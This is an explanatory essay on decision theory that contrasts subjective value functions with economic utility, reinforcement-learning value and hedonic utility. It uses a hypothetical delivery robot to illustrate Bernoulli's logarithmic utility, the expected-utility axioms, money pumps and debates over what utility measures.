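# Subjective value functions and rational choice in artificial agents, compared with economic utility

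## What is a subjective value function, and how does it differ from money and reward?

A subjective value function is a rule that specifies how much an agent cares about each possible outcome of its choices. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, and to the design of artificial agents, where someone has to decide what the agent should aim for. The function may place value on money and on things that have no price. These values may also change with the agent's condition, as when a meal becomes more appealing with hunger.

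Suppose a delivery robot is paid a fee for each parcel and keeps the money in its own account for electricity and repairs. It also has to keep its battery charged. At two in the morning, with the battery at 15 per cent, it is offered £8 to carry a parcel across town. It can take the job or return to its charger.

The robot is the agent in this example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" for an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. A machine fits in the modest sense that its program compares options and picks one, which doesn't imply that it has feelings. An outcome is a way things may turn out. For example, the parcel may arrive with the robot's battery at 3 per cent, or the battery may run out on a bridge with the parcel still on board. A preference is a comparison between two outcomes. The robot prefers charging to delivering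 if it ranks charging as more desirable or choice-worthy.

An agent's needs can differ from its desires. A need is a condition the agent must keep within bounds to continue functioning, and the robot's most obvious need is stored energy. A desire is a state that disposes the agent to bring something about, whether or not the agent needs it. If the designers also gave the robot a disposition to map streets it has never visited, that would be a desire but not a need, because nobody pays for the maps and the robot would run perfectly well without them. An agent can also need something without desiring it. A robot with no battery gauge needs charge but may have no state that disposes it to seek any.

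A choice is subjectively rational when it is best given the agent's own beliefs and values, even if those beliefs are false. If a faulty gauge reads 80 per cent, accepting the job can be subjectively rational even if the agent ends up stranded on the bridge.

### Four things that go by the name of utility or value

People use "utility" and "value" for several different quantities, and what is true of one is often false of another. The night delivery scores differently on each.

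**Money.** Strictly economic utility counts only the money, or goods with a price, that the agent itself gains or loses. By this measure, the job is worth £8 minus the cost of electricity and the cost of a tow multiplied by the chance of needing one. Battery charge matters only for what it costs and what it helps to earn, and a map nobody pays for is worth nothing. This measure is useful because anyone can check it against a bank statement, and an owner with fifty robots can add up their figures.

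**Happiness.** Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who made utility the basis of a moral theory, meant by it a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, as Broome (1991), in *Utility*, reports. Utilitarians judge a state of affairs by adding up the wellbeing of everyone in it. If u₁ is the first person's wellbeing, u₂ the second's, and so on up to n people, the total is

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

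The relief of a customer who was waiting for medicine adds to this sum, and the broken sleep of forty households woken by the robot's rattling subtracts from it. The fee counts only to the extent that it benefits someone, and the robot's own wellbeing counts only if it has any.

In modern decision theory, a utility is a number assigned to an outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. It need not measure pleasure or money. Suppose a robot prefers charging to delivering, and delivering to running out of battery. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 900, 50 and −4. When outcomes are uncertain, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter, so only the zero point and unit can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

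Preference numbers also describe only one agent at a time. Two people may have the same preferences over all options, including gambles, while one finds the best option wonderful and the other finds it merely the least bad. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody can compare or add different people's preference numbers without further assumptions. Utilitarians need those assumptions to sum utility across people. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, attributes real errors to economists' habit of using "utility" for both preference numbers and wellbeing, and advises philosophers to say "good" or "wellbeing" when that is what they mean. It remains disputed whether preference numbers measure anything beyond choices and, if so, what.

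**The state-value function.** In reinforcement learning, engineers train an agent by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward, which arrives at each step. The state-value function forecasts how much reward lies ahead. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it in essentially this way:

V_π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here s is the agent's starting situation, which includes its position, its charge and the parcels on board. The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The reward at the present step is r₀, the reward one step later is r₁, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The expectation E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

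The discount factor γ keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also makes earlier rewards count for more. In Murphy's example, where γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. When γ is 0, only the reward at the present step counts.

A rough calculation for the robot shows that the value of a state depends on the policy the robot follows. Suppose each delivery brings a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the battery is low. If the robot keeps delivering, it collects 1 now, runs flat, and collects nothing more, so the state's value is 1. If it charges for two steps and then delivers at every step (ignoring later recharges), the value is 0 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. Both policies start from the same state, with the same immediate reward available.

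The 8.1 is a discounted forecast of whatever the reward measures, so if the reward is the fee, it is a forecast of income and nothing else. The reward determines what is worth having, and the state-value function adds only foresight. In the simplest models the environment sends the reward, but Murphy also describes a more general model in which the agent computes it internally by comparing its own state with its goal. A designer can then build the reward out of needs, for instance from the distance between the battery's charge and a target level.

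Some writers treat reward and happiness as the same thing. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a reinforcement learning agent is in effect a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by the pleasure it produces, because both seek the largest total of a signal that stands in for the good. The two are similar in structure, but the robot adds up its own reward over time, whereas the utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing, and Roff accepts that utilitarianism is not a form of egoism. The two sums would roughly match if a designer defined the reward as the town's total happiness. A reward of 1 per parcel doesn't measure that happiness, and nothing in the mathematics implies that the robot feels pleasure when it receives the reward.

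### How utility came apart from money

Early students of probability valued a gamble by its expected money, which they calculated by multiplying each prize by its probability and adding up the results. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli gave a colleague a problem that made this rule look absurd. In the version that became standard, Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first throw, two on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time.

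The game has a 1/2 chance of ending on the first throw with a prize of one ducat, which adds half a ducat to the expected winnings. It has a 1/4 chance of ending on the second throw with a prize of two ducats, which adds another half. Every later possible throw also adds half a ducat, so the expected winnings are infinite. By the old rule, Paul should refuse any finite sum for his place in the game. Yet three times in four he wins two ducats or less, and a buyer who paid him twenty ducats would make a profit only one time in 32. Economists and philosophers call this the St Petersburg paradox, after the academy whose journal printed the most famous reply.

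That reply came from Nicolaus's cousin, Daniel Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, a 1738 paper translated from Latin. He observed that the price of a thing is the same for everyone, while its utility depends on the circumstances of the person making the estimate. He therefore proposed averaging the utilities of the prizes instead of their amounts. This average is now called expected utility.

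He then proposed a shape for the utility of wealth. A small gain dx, to someone who already has x, brings an increase in utility of b·dx/x, where b is a constant. The richer the person, the less the same gain adds. Summing these small steps from a starting fortune a up to a larger fortune x gives

utility gained = b·log(x/a)

With b equal to 1 and natural logarithms, an agent who has 10 ducats and receives 10 more gains log 2, or about 0.69, in subjective value. An agent who has 1,000 ducats and receives the same amount gains log 1.01, or about 0.01. The poorer agent's gain is roughly seventy times as large, assuming that the two people's gains can be compared on the same curve.

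The formula also applies to Bernoulli's opening example. A very poor man has a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, at even odds, so its expected money value is 10,000. Bernoulli thought the man should sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. Under the logarithmic rule, a man with 100 ducats should value the ticket at only about 1,300, so he should sell. Buying makes sense for anyone with more than 49,500 ducats. When such a buyer takes the ticket, both gain expected utility, even though the poor man gives up 1,000 ducats in expected money.

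Bernoulli applies the same reasoning to insurance. A merchant has goods worth 10,000 roubles at sea, on a route where five ships in a hundred sink, and an insurer charges 800 roubles to cover them. The expected loss is 500 roubles, so a merchant who considered only money would always decline. Bernoulli calculates that the merchant should insure if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 roubles, and that an insurer with more than about 14,243 roubles should accept.

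The rule gives the coin game a small value, even though its expected payout is infinite. The chance to play is worth two ducats to Paul if he owns nothing, about three if he owns ten, about four if he owns a hundred and about six if he owns a thousand. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician in Geneva, had much the same idea ten years earlier. He assumed that the value of money grows as its square root, and calculated that the game was worth 2.9 ducats.

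Logarithmic utility does not fully solve the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, if the prizes grow so fast that each has twice the utility of the last, the expected utility is infinite again. Some theorists have favored a ceiling on utility because it would prevent this. Even so, the 1738 paper showed that an agent can weigh outcomes by their probabilities and still turn down a gamble with the higher expected payout.

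Nicolaus was content with his cousin's method when a man values his own prospects, but thought the matter different when a third person, in the position of a judge, has to value them fairly. A judge has good reason to prefer a figure that does not depend on who holds the ticket, as do people drawing up a firm's accounts or a contract between strangers.

### What a subjective value function adds

Bernoulli made utility a nonlinear function of wealth, but wealth is still its only input. He defined wealth broadly, to include food, clothing, anything else that can satisfy a want, and the ability to earn, but he measured all of it in ducats. For example, a beggar who would accept no less than a hundred ducats to give up begging forever has wealth worth a hundred ducats.

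One of Bernoulli's own examples does not fit this. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom will value a gain of 2,000 more highly than a poorer free man does. Bernoulli sets these cases aside as "exceedingly rare exceptions" and goes on to the smooth curve. For an agent with needs, such cases are routine. If a robot has 15 per cent of its charge and needs 20 per cent to cross town, the next five points are worth far more to it than the ten after that, whatever its bank balance.

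A subjective value function takes the prisoner's case as normal. One can write it v(o, z), where o is the outcome and z is the agent's internal state. Give the delivery robot these values, in arbitrary units:

| Outcome | Value at 90% charge | Value at 15% charge |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £8 | 8 | 8 |
| Map a new street | 5 | 5 |
| Fill the battery | 1 | 30 |

The robot takes the parcel at 90 per cent and goes home at 15 per cent. If the only job on offer at 90 per cent pays £4, and the robot values every pound at one unit, it turns the job down and maps a street. No utility curve over wealth can produce that last choice, because the map changes nobody's wealth. People also value many outcomes for reasons other than wealth. Robert Aumann, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives entering a monastery and climbing a mountain as examples of prizes that are not commodities.

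Letting value depend on the agent's condition can conflict with the best-known theory of choice under uncertainty, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage required that the desirability of an outcome not depend on which state of the world is actual. If the battery level is part of the state of the world, the table breaks that rule. The usual solution is to describe outcomes more fully, so that "£8 and a nearly flat battery" and "£8 and a full one" are different outcomes, each with a fixed value. This is awkward because Savage's agent must rank every pairing of outcomes with states, including "arrives fully charged" in the state where the battery has died.

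A robot that values only money will often behave the same way as the robot in the table. It will also go home to charge at 15 per cent, because a robot with a flat battery earns no fees. The earlier calculation, 8.1 against 1, gives this result without placing any value on the battery itself. The two robots behave differently when charging no longer helps to earn money. Suppose the owner announces that tonight's shift is the last before the robot retires, and that towing will be free. The money-valuing robot takes the £8 and lets the battery run flat. The robot in the table, at 15 per cent, still goes back to its charger, and would turn down any fee below £30 to do so.

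The £30 falls to £1 once the battery is nearly full, though no market has changed, and the robot will never sell the charge it gets by forgoing the fee. An economist may still fairly call the £30 a price, since it shows what charge is worth to the robot in money, which is useful to anyone who has to bargain with such a robot.

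## When is it rational to choose by one's own values?

On its last night in service, the robot with the table of values would turn down £29 to go home and recharge a battery it will never use again. This choice loses money, but most decision theorists would not call it irrational. They judge an agent by whether its preferences are consistent and its choices follow from them, and hardly at all by what the preferences are for. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, a survey for AI researchers, counts a choice as rational when the agent prefers no available alternative to it. The agent need not calculate anything, so a traveller who copies a better-informed companion with the same tastes can be choosing rationally.

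### The four axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for the agent to be described as maximising expected utility. The options in their theory are lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a known probability for each. A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, and A ∼ B means that it finds them equally good. {pA, (1−p)C} is a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries.

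| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, A ≼ B or B ≼ A | The agent can compare any two options |
| Transitivity | If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C | The comparisons form an order, with ties allowed |
| Continuity | If A ≼ B ≼ C, then for some p, {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B | Some gamble between the worse and the better option is exactly as good as the one in the middle |
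| Independence | For any C and any p above 0, A ≼ B exactly when {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C} | Mixing the same third option into both sides, with the same probability, leaves the comparison unchanged |

Each of the four has its critics. The theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states for a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries one can build from them, is that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

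L ≼ M exactly when EU(L) ≤ EU(M)

where EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₖu(Oₖ)

Here O₁ to Oₖ are the possible outcomes of lottery L and p₁ to pₖ are their probabilities. The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, as before, so a·u + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such an agent behaves as if it maximised the average of u.

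### Measuring a utility with lotteries

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to rank gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The outcomes are numbered 2 and 4 in the first gamble, and 0 and 5 in the second. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, 10 can replace 5, and then the second gamble has the higher average, 5 against 3.

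The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that gambles themselves could reveal how large the gaps between utilities are, and von Neumann and Morgenstern used the same idea. Take three outcomes for the delivery robot: stranded without pay, home safely with £6, and home safely with £10. Give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. A tester then offers the robot a choice between a sure £6 and a lottery with a chance p of £10, in which losing means being stranded. When p is 0.5 the robot keeps the £6. When p is 0.95 it takes the lottery. The tester narrows the range until the robot finds the two offers equal, and suppose this happens at 0.84. Then

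u(£6) = 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0 = 0.84

A robot that minds being stranded only because it loses the fee would reach the same point at 0.6, since a 0.6 chance of £10 is worth £6 on average. The two robots get different results on the test even though both rank £10 as best and being stranded as worst.

Multiplying the first robot's numbers by 25 and subtracting 15 gives −15 for being stranded, 6 for the safe £6 and 10 for the £10. These new numbers represent the same preferences.

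The procedure also shows the main idea of the proof. Continuity guarantees that every outcome has a matching lottery between the best outcome and the worst. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its match. For instance, a coin toss between £6 and £10 becomes a lottery with a 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.92 chance of £10 and a 0.08 chance of being stranded. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of getting the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

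### When the probabilities are also the agent's own

In these lotteries, each option comes with known probabilities, as in roulette, but a robot setting off across town has no such probabilities for what might happen on the way. Even with good records, it has to judge how relevant last winter's breakdowns are to tonight's trip.

Savage dealt with this by starting from acts whose outcomes depend on an unknown state of the world. If f is an act, f(s) is its outcome in state s. Savage proved that when an agent's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u, such that the agent always ranks acts by

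U(f) = u(f(s₁))·P(s₁) + u(f(s₂))·P(s₂) + …

On the usual reading, u represents what the agent wants and P what it believes, and both belong to the agent.

An agent's preferences between bets can reveal its beliefs. Suppose a tester offers the robot a choice between two bets. One pays £5 if the road turns out to be blocked, and the other pays £5 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where 20 of the 100 balls are red. A robot that finds the two bets equally good is treating the chance of a blocked road as 0.2. The test works only if the prize is worth the same to the robot whether or not the road is blocked. If the prize were a spare battery, the robot might bet on the blocked road because it would need the battery in that case, and the tester would overestimate the probability it assigns to a blockage. Savage's requirement that an outcome be equally desirable in every state rules this out, which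 is one reason he could not easily drop it. Another of his axioms requires that the agent prefer to bet on the same event whatever the size of the prize.

AI researchers have adopted much of this theory. Naudé (2023) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* that an agent following it starts with some probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives. Researchers still disagree about where the starting probabilities should come from.

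### Two robots and two jobs

Job A pays £10 but has a 0.2 chance of leaving a robot stranded and unpaid. Job B pays £6 safely. One robot counts only money. A more cautious robot values money the same way but also counts being stranded as −15.

| Robot | Believed risk | Job A | Job B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only money | 0.2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 6 | A |
| Cautious | 0.2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−15) = 5 | 6 | B |
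| Cautious, but wrong about the risk | 0.05 | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−15) = 8.75 | 6 | A |

The money-only robot and the cautious robot are both rational when they know the true risk. They agree on every fact and differ only over how bad it is to be stranded. The money-only robot would switch to job B if the risk rose above 0.4, while the cautious robot switches at 0.16, which is 1 minus the 0.84 from the lottery test.

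The cautious robot's choice costs £2 a night in expected income, and an owner who lives off the fees has reason to object. Doyle separates an artificial agent's own preferences from the utility it has for its designer, its user and bystanders. These can differ because of a design error, on purpose, or because the agent changes its preferences with experience. So a robot can be rational and still be a poor investment. But if the −15 stands for a towing bill the owner has to pay, the owner should count it too, and should also want job B.

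The cautious robot that believes the risk is only 0.05 makes a subjectively rational choice when it takes job A, but the choice is a mistake because that belief is false. At the true risk, job A is worth 5 to it by its own values, and job B is worth 6. The choice is a mistake even on the four nights in five when the robot gets home with £10, because the comparison uses the real odds rather than one night's result. The robot's values are not at fault, and it will choose job B once someone tells it the true risk.

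One can also ask whether the false belief was reasonable. It was if the robot relied on a gauge with a perfect record, but not if it ignored a month of its own breakdowns. In a handbook chapter on decision theory, the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes this question from whether the agent's attitudes are consistent. The axioms of decision theory constrain preferences as logic constrains beliefs. They can reveal conflicts among an agent's attitudes, but not whether consistent attitudes fit the evidence.

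### Why preferences should not run in a circle

The best-known argument for transitivity is that an agent who violates it can end up paying for something it already had. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with an example from 1955. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. They would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps the candidate is back with the original offer and $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

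The argument works only if the agent loses something it values. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in losing money one has no wish to keep. If the agent were a robot that cared only about charge, the dean would have to ask for charge instead of money. The argument is therefore a suitable test for subjective values, because the standards it uses are the agent's own.

A candidate who knows the dean's plan can escape the simplest version, in which only the final swap carries a fee, by reasoning backwards. If they held the associate post, they would pay to swap it for the full professorship. Accepting the associate post therefore means ending up with the full professorship minus the fee, and they prefer the assistant post to that. So they make only the first swap and pay nothing.

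Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, close this escape by changing the order of the offers. In our example, the dean would first offer to confirm the full professorship for $20 and end the matter. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post for free. If they refuse that too, the dean offers the assistant post, and if they turn this down, they keep the full professorship without paying. The candidate would accept the assistant post at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between associate and assistant, and they would take associate. The first offer is therefore a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post. They choose the full professorship, paying $20 for a job they could have kept for free.

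The candidate falls into this trap by thinking ahead, which is how they avoided the simpler one. The reasoning is also more robust because each recommended move ends the dealing, so we don't have to assume that the candidate would still expect to choose rationally after making an irrational move.

An agent that never meets such a dean loses nothing by having circular preferences. Gustafsson needs only a possible case, since the purpose is to expose a fault in the preferences, and that seems enough for a theory of rationality. But a possible case is not enough to predict how machines will behave. EJT, a writer on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage contain nothing about exploitation, so anyone who wants a conclusion about exploitation has to argue for it separately. Harris, summarising a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, reports that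 Bales rejects all three steps of a common forecast: that AI systems will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what such agents will do.

The money pump also concerns preferences that an agent holds at one time. A robot that prefers delivering at 90 per cent charge and charging at 15 per cent does not have circular preferences, but it can lose money in a similar way. In the earlier table, filling the battery is worth 1 to the robot at 90 per cent and 30 at 15 per cent. If it considers only its present values, it will sell tonight's charging slot for £2 while its battery is nearly full, then buy the slot back for £29 when the battery runs low. It ends up with the same slot and £27 less. A robot that foresees the second trade will refuse the first, because it values the £27 at both times. An agent whose needs change therefore has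 to forecast its own preferences as well as road conditions.

### What the theorems leave open

Money, pleasure and survival don't appear in either theorem. A designer can therefore add a need, a promise or a concern for bystanders to a robot's values and still use the same arithmetic for risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that many people wrongly think a utility function must ignore ethics, a misconception encouraged by the selfish agents in economic models. If it matters that the agent itself would be lying, the description of the outcome can include that.

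The same openness applies to economic objectives. We cannot call the money-only robot irrational for not minding a night on the bridge. But expected money does not define preference for every agent. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, calls the interpretation on which it does "silly", although preferences defined in this way would satisfy the coherence axioms. On that interpretation, Bernoulli's merchant would be irrational to insure his cargo, however small the rest of his fortune.

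A theory this permissive may rule out very little. The candidate in the dean's office could claim that a full professorship chosen over an associate post is a different outcome from a full professorship given up for an assistant post. The preferences are then no longer circular. Anyone can excuse almost any pattern of choice in the same way. Some theorists respond by limiting which differences can make two outcomes distinct. Gustafsson, for example, treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. Others accept the point and treat expected utility as a way of organising an agent's beliefs and desires, not as a test that the agent could fail.

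Limiting which differences between outcomes count seems better for anyone who wants to use the theory to criticise choices, but it requires some judgement about which preferences are reasonable before the axioms can be applied. This is less of a problem for a designed agent. If engineers write down the outcomes and their values before deploying the robot, they cannot later excuse a bad choice by introducing a new outcome. The problem remains serious when an observer has to infer an agent's values from its behaviour.

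### Hume and two objections

The theorems also permit ends that strike most people as mad. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume accepted the same conclusion in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. He argued that reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects, and that neither moves people to act unless they already care about something. A merchant, for example, adds up an account because he wants to pay a debt. Reason alone cannot oppose a passion, because only a contrary impulse can do that and reason supplies none. Nor can a passion be false, since it doesn't represent anything. Hume concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

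Hume therefore holds that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. Neither is choosing one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, so his view is no defence of selfishness. He counts a passion as unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or when the agent picks means that will not achieve the end, and even then he blames the judgement and not the passion. The cautious robot is a good example because its caution rests on the wrong figure for the risk.

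Modern decision theory requires an agent's passions to form a consistent ranking, though Hume did not. Wedgwood argues that the Humean version of the theory fails at this point, because a Humean has to explain what sort of mental state a preference is.

If preferences are likings, they need not form a ranking. Someone can, without being irrational, enjoy a friend's company for its wit and dislike it for its callousness. If preferences are choices, they can depend on what else is available. Suppose a person considers a career in the army and a career in the church so different that neither is better, and would be willing to choose either. If the same army career is then also offered with $500 more in salary, the person would no longer choose the original army job, because the better-paid version is preferable, but could still reasonably choose the church. The person now ranks the church above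 the original army job and did not do so before, and no fixed set of utilities can represent that change.

Wedgwood allows that judgements about which option is better would satisfy the coherence axioms if they compared how good the agent expects each option to be. But then expected goodness guides the choice, and utility as a measure of preference is redundant. Wedgwood concludes that rational agents maximise expected "choiceworthiness", a special kind of goodness, and not the satisfaction of their preferences.

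This is a strong objection to anyone who expects an agent's likings to form a consistent ranking already. It is weaker against a robot built around an explicit value function. The robot forms its preferences by comparing average values, so they are coherent for the same reason that comparisons of expected money are. Wedgwood could fairly reply that "preference" is then only a name for the result of the calculation, but a designer can accept this without giving anything up. Conflicting likings are still a problem at an earlier stage, when the designer must find a way to combine separate measures for low charge and curiosity into a single ranking.

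Another objection is that coherence and good forecasting are not enough to make a machine rational. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, argue that a rational machine must also reason about what its ends should be. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should work out what people want, while remaining uncertain about it, instead of optimising fixed objectives. Wright and Sparks consider this an improvement but object that people sometimes want bad things. In their view, a machine that finds clever means to pointless ends is not really intelligent, even if humans chose those ends.

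A Humean can agree that the machine's ends are pointless and still deny that it has reasoned badly. The Humean can also ask where the machine would get a standard of good ends, since one written in by engineers looks like another preference. This objection is not decisive, because engineers also write the rules by which a machine weighs evidence, and nobody concludes from this that its beliefs cannot be mistaken.

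The difference would show if the cautious robot learned that its −15 was a typo for −1.5. With the intended figure, job A is worth 7.7 and the robot should take it. A purely Humean robot has no reason to change its mind unless it also cares what its designers meant. Russell's kind of robot would treat the −15 as evidence of what its owner wants, and would have reason to ask. Wright and Sparks's machine would consider how bad being stranded really is for a robot, and might decide that both figures were wrong.

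## Does a utility number stand for choices, pleasure or desires?

The cautious robot's engineers wrote a value of −15 for being stranded into its program, where anyone with access can read it. An observer cannot look up such a number in a person, or in a machine that learned its values during training, and sees only what these agents do. The theorems of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage show only that a consistent agent behaves as if it maximised some utility. Economists and philosophers disagree about what that utility is. Behaviourists treat it as a summary of the agent's choices, and hedonists as a measure of its pleasure. Others think it measures desires, or evaluations that the agent stores and consults when it chooses.

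### Utility as a summary of choices

*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defines behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs in social science only redescribe behaviour. In economics, it usually takes the form of revealed preference theory, which infers what agents prefer from what they choose. If a robot always goes home to charge when it could make a delivery instead, charging gets a higher utility number than delivering. A behaviourist takes that number only as a redescription of the robot's choices.

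Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives two reasons why economists liked this approach. It freed them from an outdated psychology in which people always pursue pleasure, and it relied on choices, which others can observe, whereas happiness can be known only through introspection. The approach also suits agents whose inner workings are unfamiliar. For instance, researchers can fit utilities to a language model's answers without first settling whether the model wants anything.

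Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong version of the view that utility stands for choices in their 2008 essay, "The case for mindless economics". They held that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories that predict the same choices are equivalent. Dietrich and List reply that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Archaeologists, for example, have only pots and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived.

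Dietrich and List then argue that preferences are real mental states. Our best theories of decision-making all contain preferences and beliefs, or functions that play the same role. Scientists in other fields accept that whatever their best theories require is real, unless they have separate reasons to doubt the theory. Physicists accept electrons on this basis, and Dietrich and List argue that economists should treat preferences the same way. They define a preference as a state that motivates the agent's actions, so their conclusion doesn't depend on what, if anything, the state feels like.

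People often violate the axioms of expected utility, which could be a reason to doubt the theories. But giving up expected utility would not remove preferences and beliefs, because the newer, more psychological theories also contain them. The argument is less likely to persuade someone who regards even electrons as useful fictions.

Dietrich and List also use an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest a large, a medium and a small apple. The guest, who would take the largest at home, takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone yields both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking approval, or ranking apples together with the situations they appear in, and the choices fit all three explanations. Dietrich and List think one of them can still be correct, and that economists could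 look for it by asking the guest or by observing the guest in new situations.

A behaviourist can accept the new situations, since they only add more choices to the record. Two agents that would choose alike in every situation are harder to deal with. Suppose one robot computes its choices from a stored value for charge, while another looks them up in an enormous list that engineers copied from the first robot's behaviour. For a strict behaviourist, both have the same utility and there is nothing more to say. But an engineer who wants the first robot to care less about charge can change one number and shift its choices in thousands of situations, whereas the list contains no such number to change. People who build or repair agents therefore have good reason to be mentalists, even if an outside tester can observe only choices.

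### Utility as pleasure

The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons followed Bentham in treating utility as a matter of happiness. Harsanyi objects that much of what people want lies outside their own minds. They want to actually succeed and be loved by other people, and an illusion of success would not satisfy them even if it felt exactly the same.

People also want good things for others. Parents who make sacrifices for a child may enjoy doing so, but Harsanyi thinks their main aim is the child's happiness. A hedonist could answer that they would not make the sacrifices if they got no satisfaction from them. But the satisfaction depends on the desire, so it cannot explain the desire. In Harsanyi's example, a sports fan enjoys the team's victory because the fan already wanted the team to win. Someone who didn't care would get no pleasure from the same result.

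Harsanyi calls desires "autonomous" when they don't rest on expected pleasure or pain. His most basic examples are hunger and curiosity. People sometimes eat because they expect to enjoy the food or because their hunger is unpleasant. At other times they eat simply because they are hungry, even though the hunger doesn't bother them and they have hardly thought about enjoying the meal. Similarly, we can explain the delivery robot's return to its charger at 15 per cent without supposing that the robot enjoys charging.

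Hedonism does better as an account of how people correct their desires. Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, describes a woman who longs to travel abroad. When she goes, the flights bore her, she hates the food, and the crowds of strangers frighten her. Her desire fades, and Pollock thinks she would be irrational if it didn't. He concludes that people ultimately evaluate things by a feeling of liking their current situation, which he admits is close to Bentham's view.

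Pollock measures the value of a situation by how much the agent would like it if the agent knew all the relevant facts, rather than by this feeling alone. He illustrates this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which can make the world seem any way the user chooses. The machine could convince Pollock that he had found a unified theory of physics, and he would be delighted, but he sees no reason in this to enter it, because he wants to find the theory, not just believe that he has.

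Harsanyi makes a similar correction to preferences. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, although only medicine A would help. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for A. Likewise, the cautious robot with the wrong figure for the risk actually prefers job A but has an informed preference for job B.

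For ethics and welfare economics, Harsanyi defines a person's utility by informed preferences. This definition loses the main advantage of behaviourism, because nobody can observe what Ron would want if he knew more. It would also be wrong for a pharmacist who needs to predict what Ron will ask for.

### Utility as desire

Harsanyi argues that desires alone cannot define a utility function because they don't include the agent's priorities. He points out that calling one desire "stronger" than another is ambiguous. Jack, a heavy smoker, has decided after much thought that he should quit and has sought medical help, but he still gives in to almost every urge. His desire to smoke may feel more intense than his desire to quit, and it has more effect on what he does, yet he would prefer to have the desire to quit satisfied. Defining his utility function requires knowing his preference, meaning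 which desire he would put ahead of the other.

Brain research gives another reason to separate desire from pleasure. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes evidence that wanting and liking depend on different neural processes, and that researchers can suppress one without affecting the other. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but rats deprived of salt start to want it before they have tasted it in that state and learned that they now like it.

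Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that have taken on good or bad feelings through past rewards. These feelings can spread, so after an assault a person may fear the street where it happened, and someone who avoids zoos for fear of snakes may become anxious about any occasion that could lead to an invitation to a zoo. In reinforcement learning, an agent similarly passes the value of a state back to the states that lead to it. On this account, a person stores evaluations rather than working them out each time. Sotala concedes that the theory isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain people who act against the desires they want to have.

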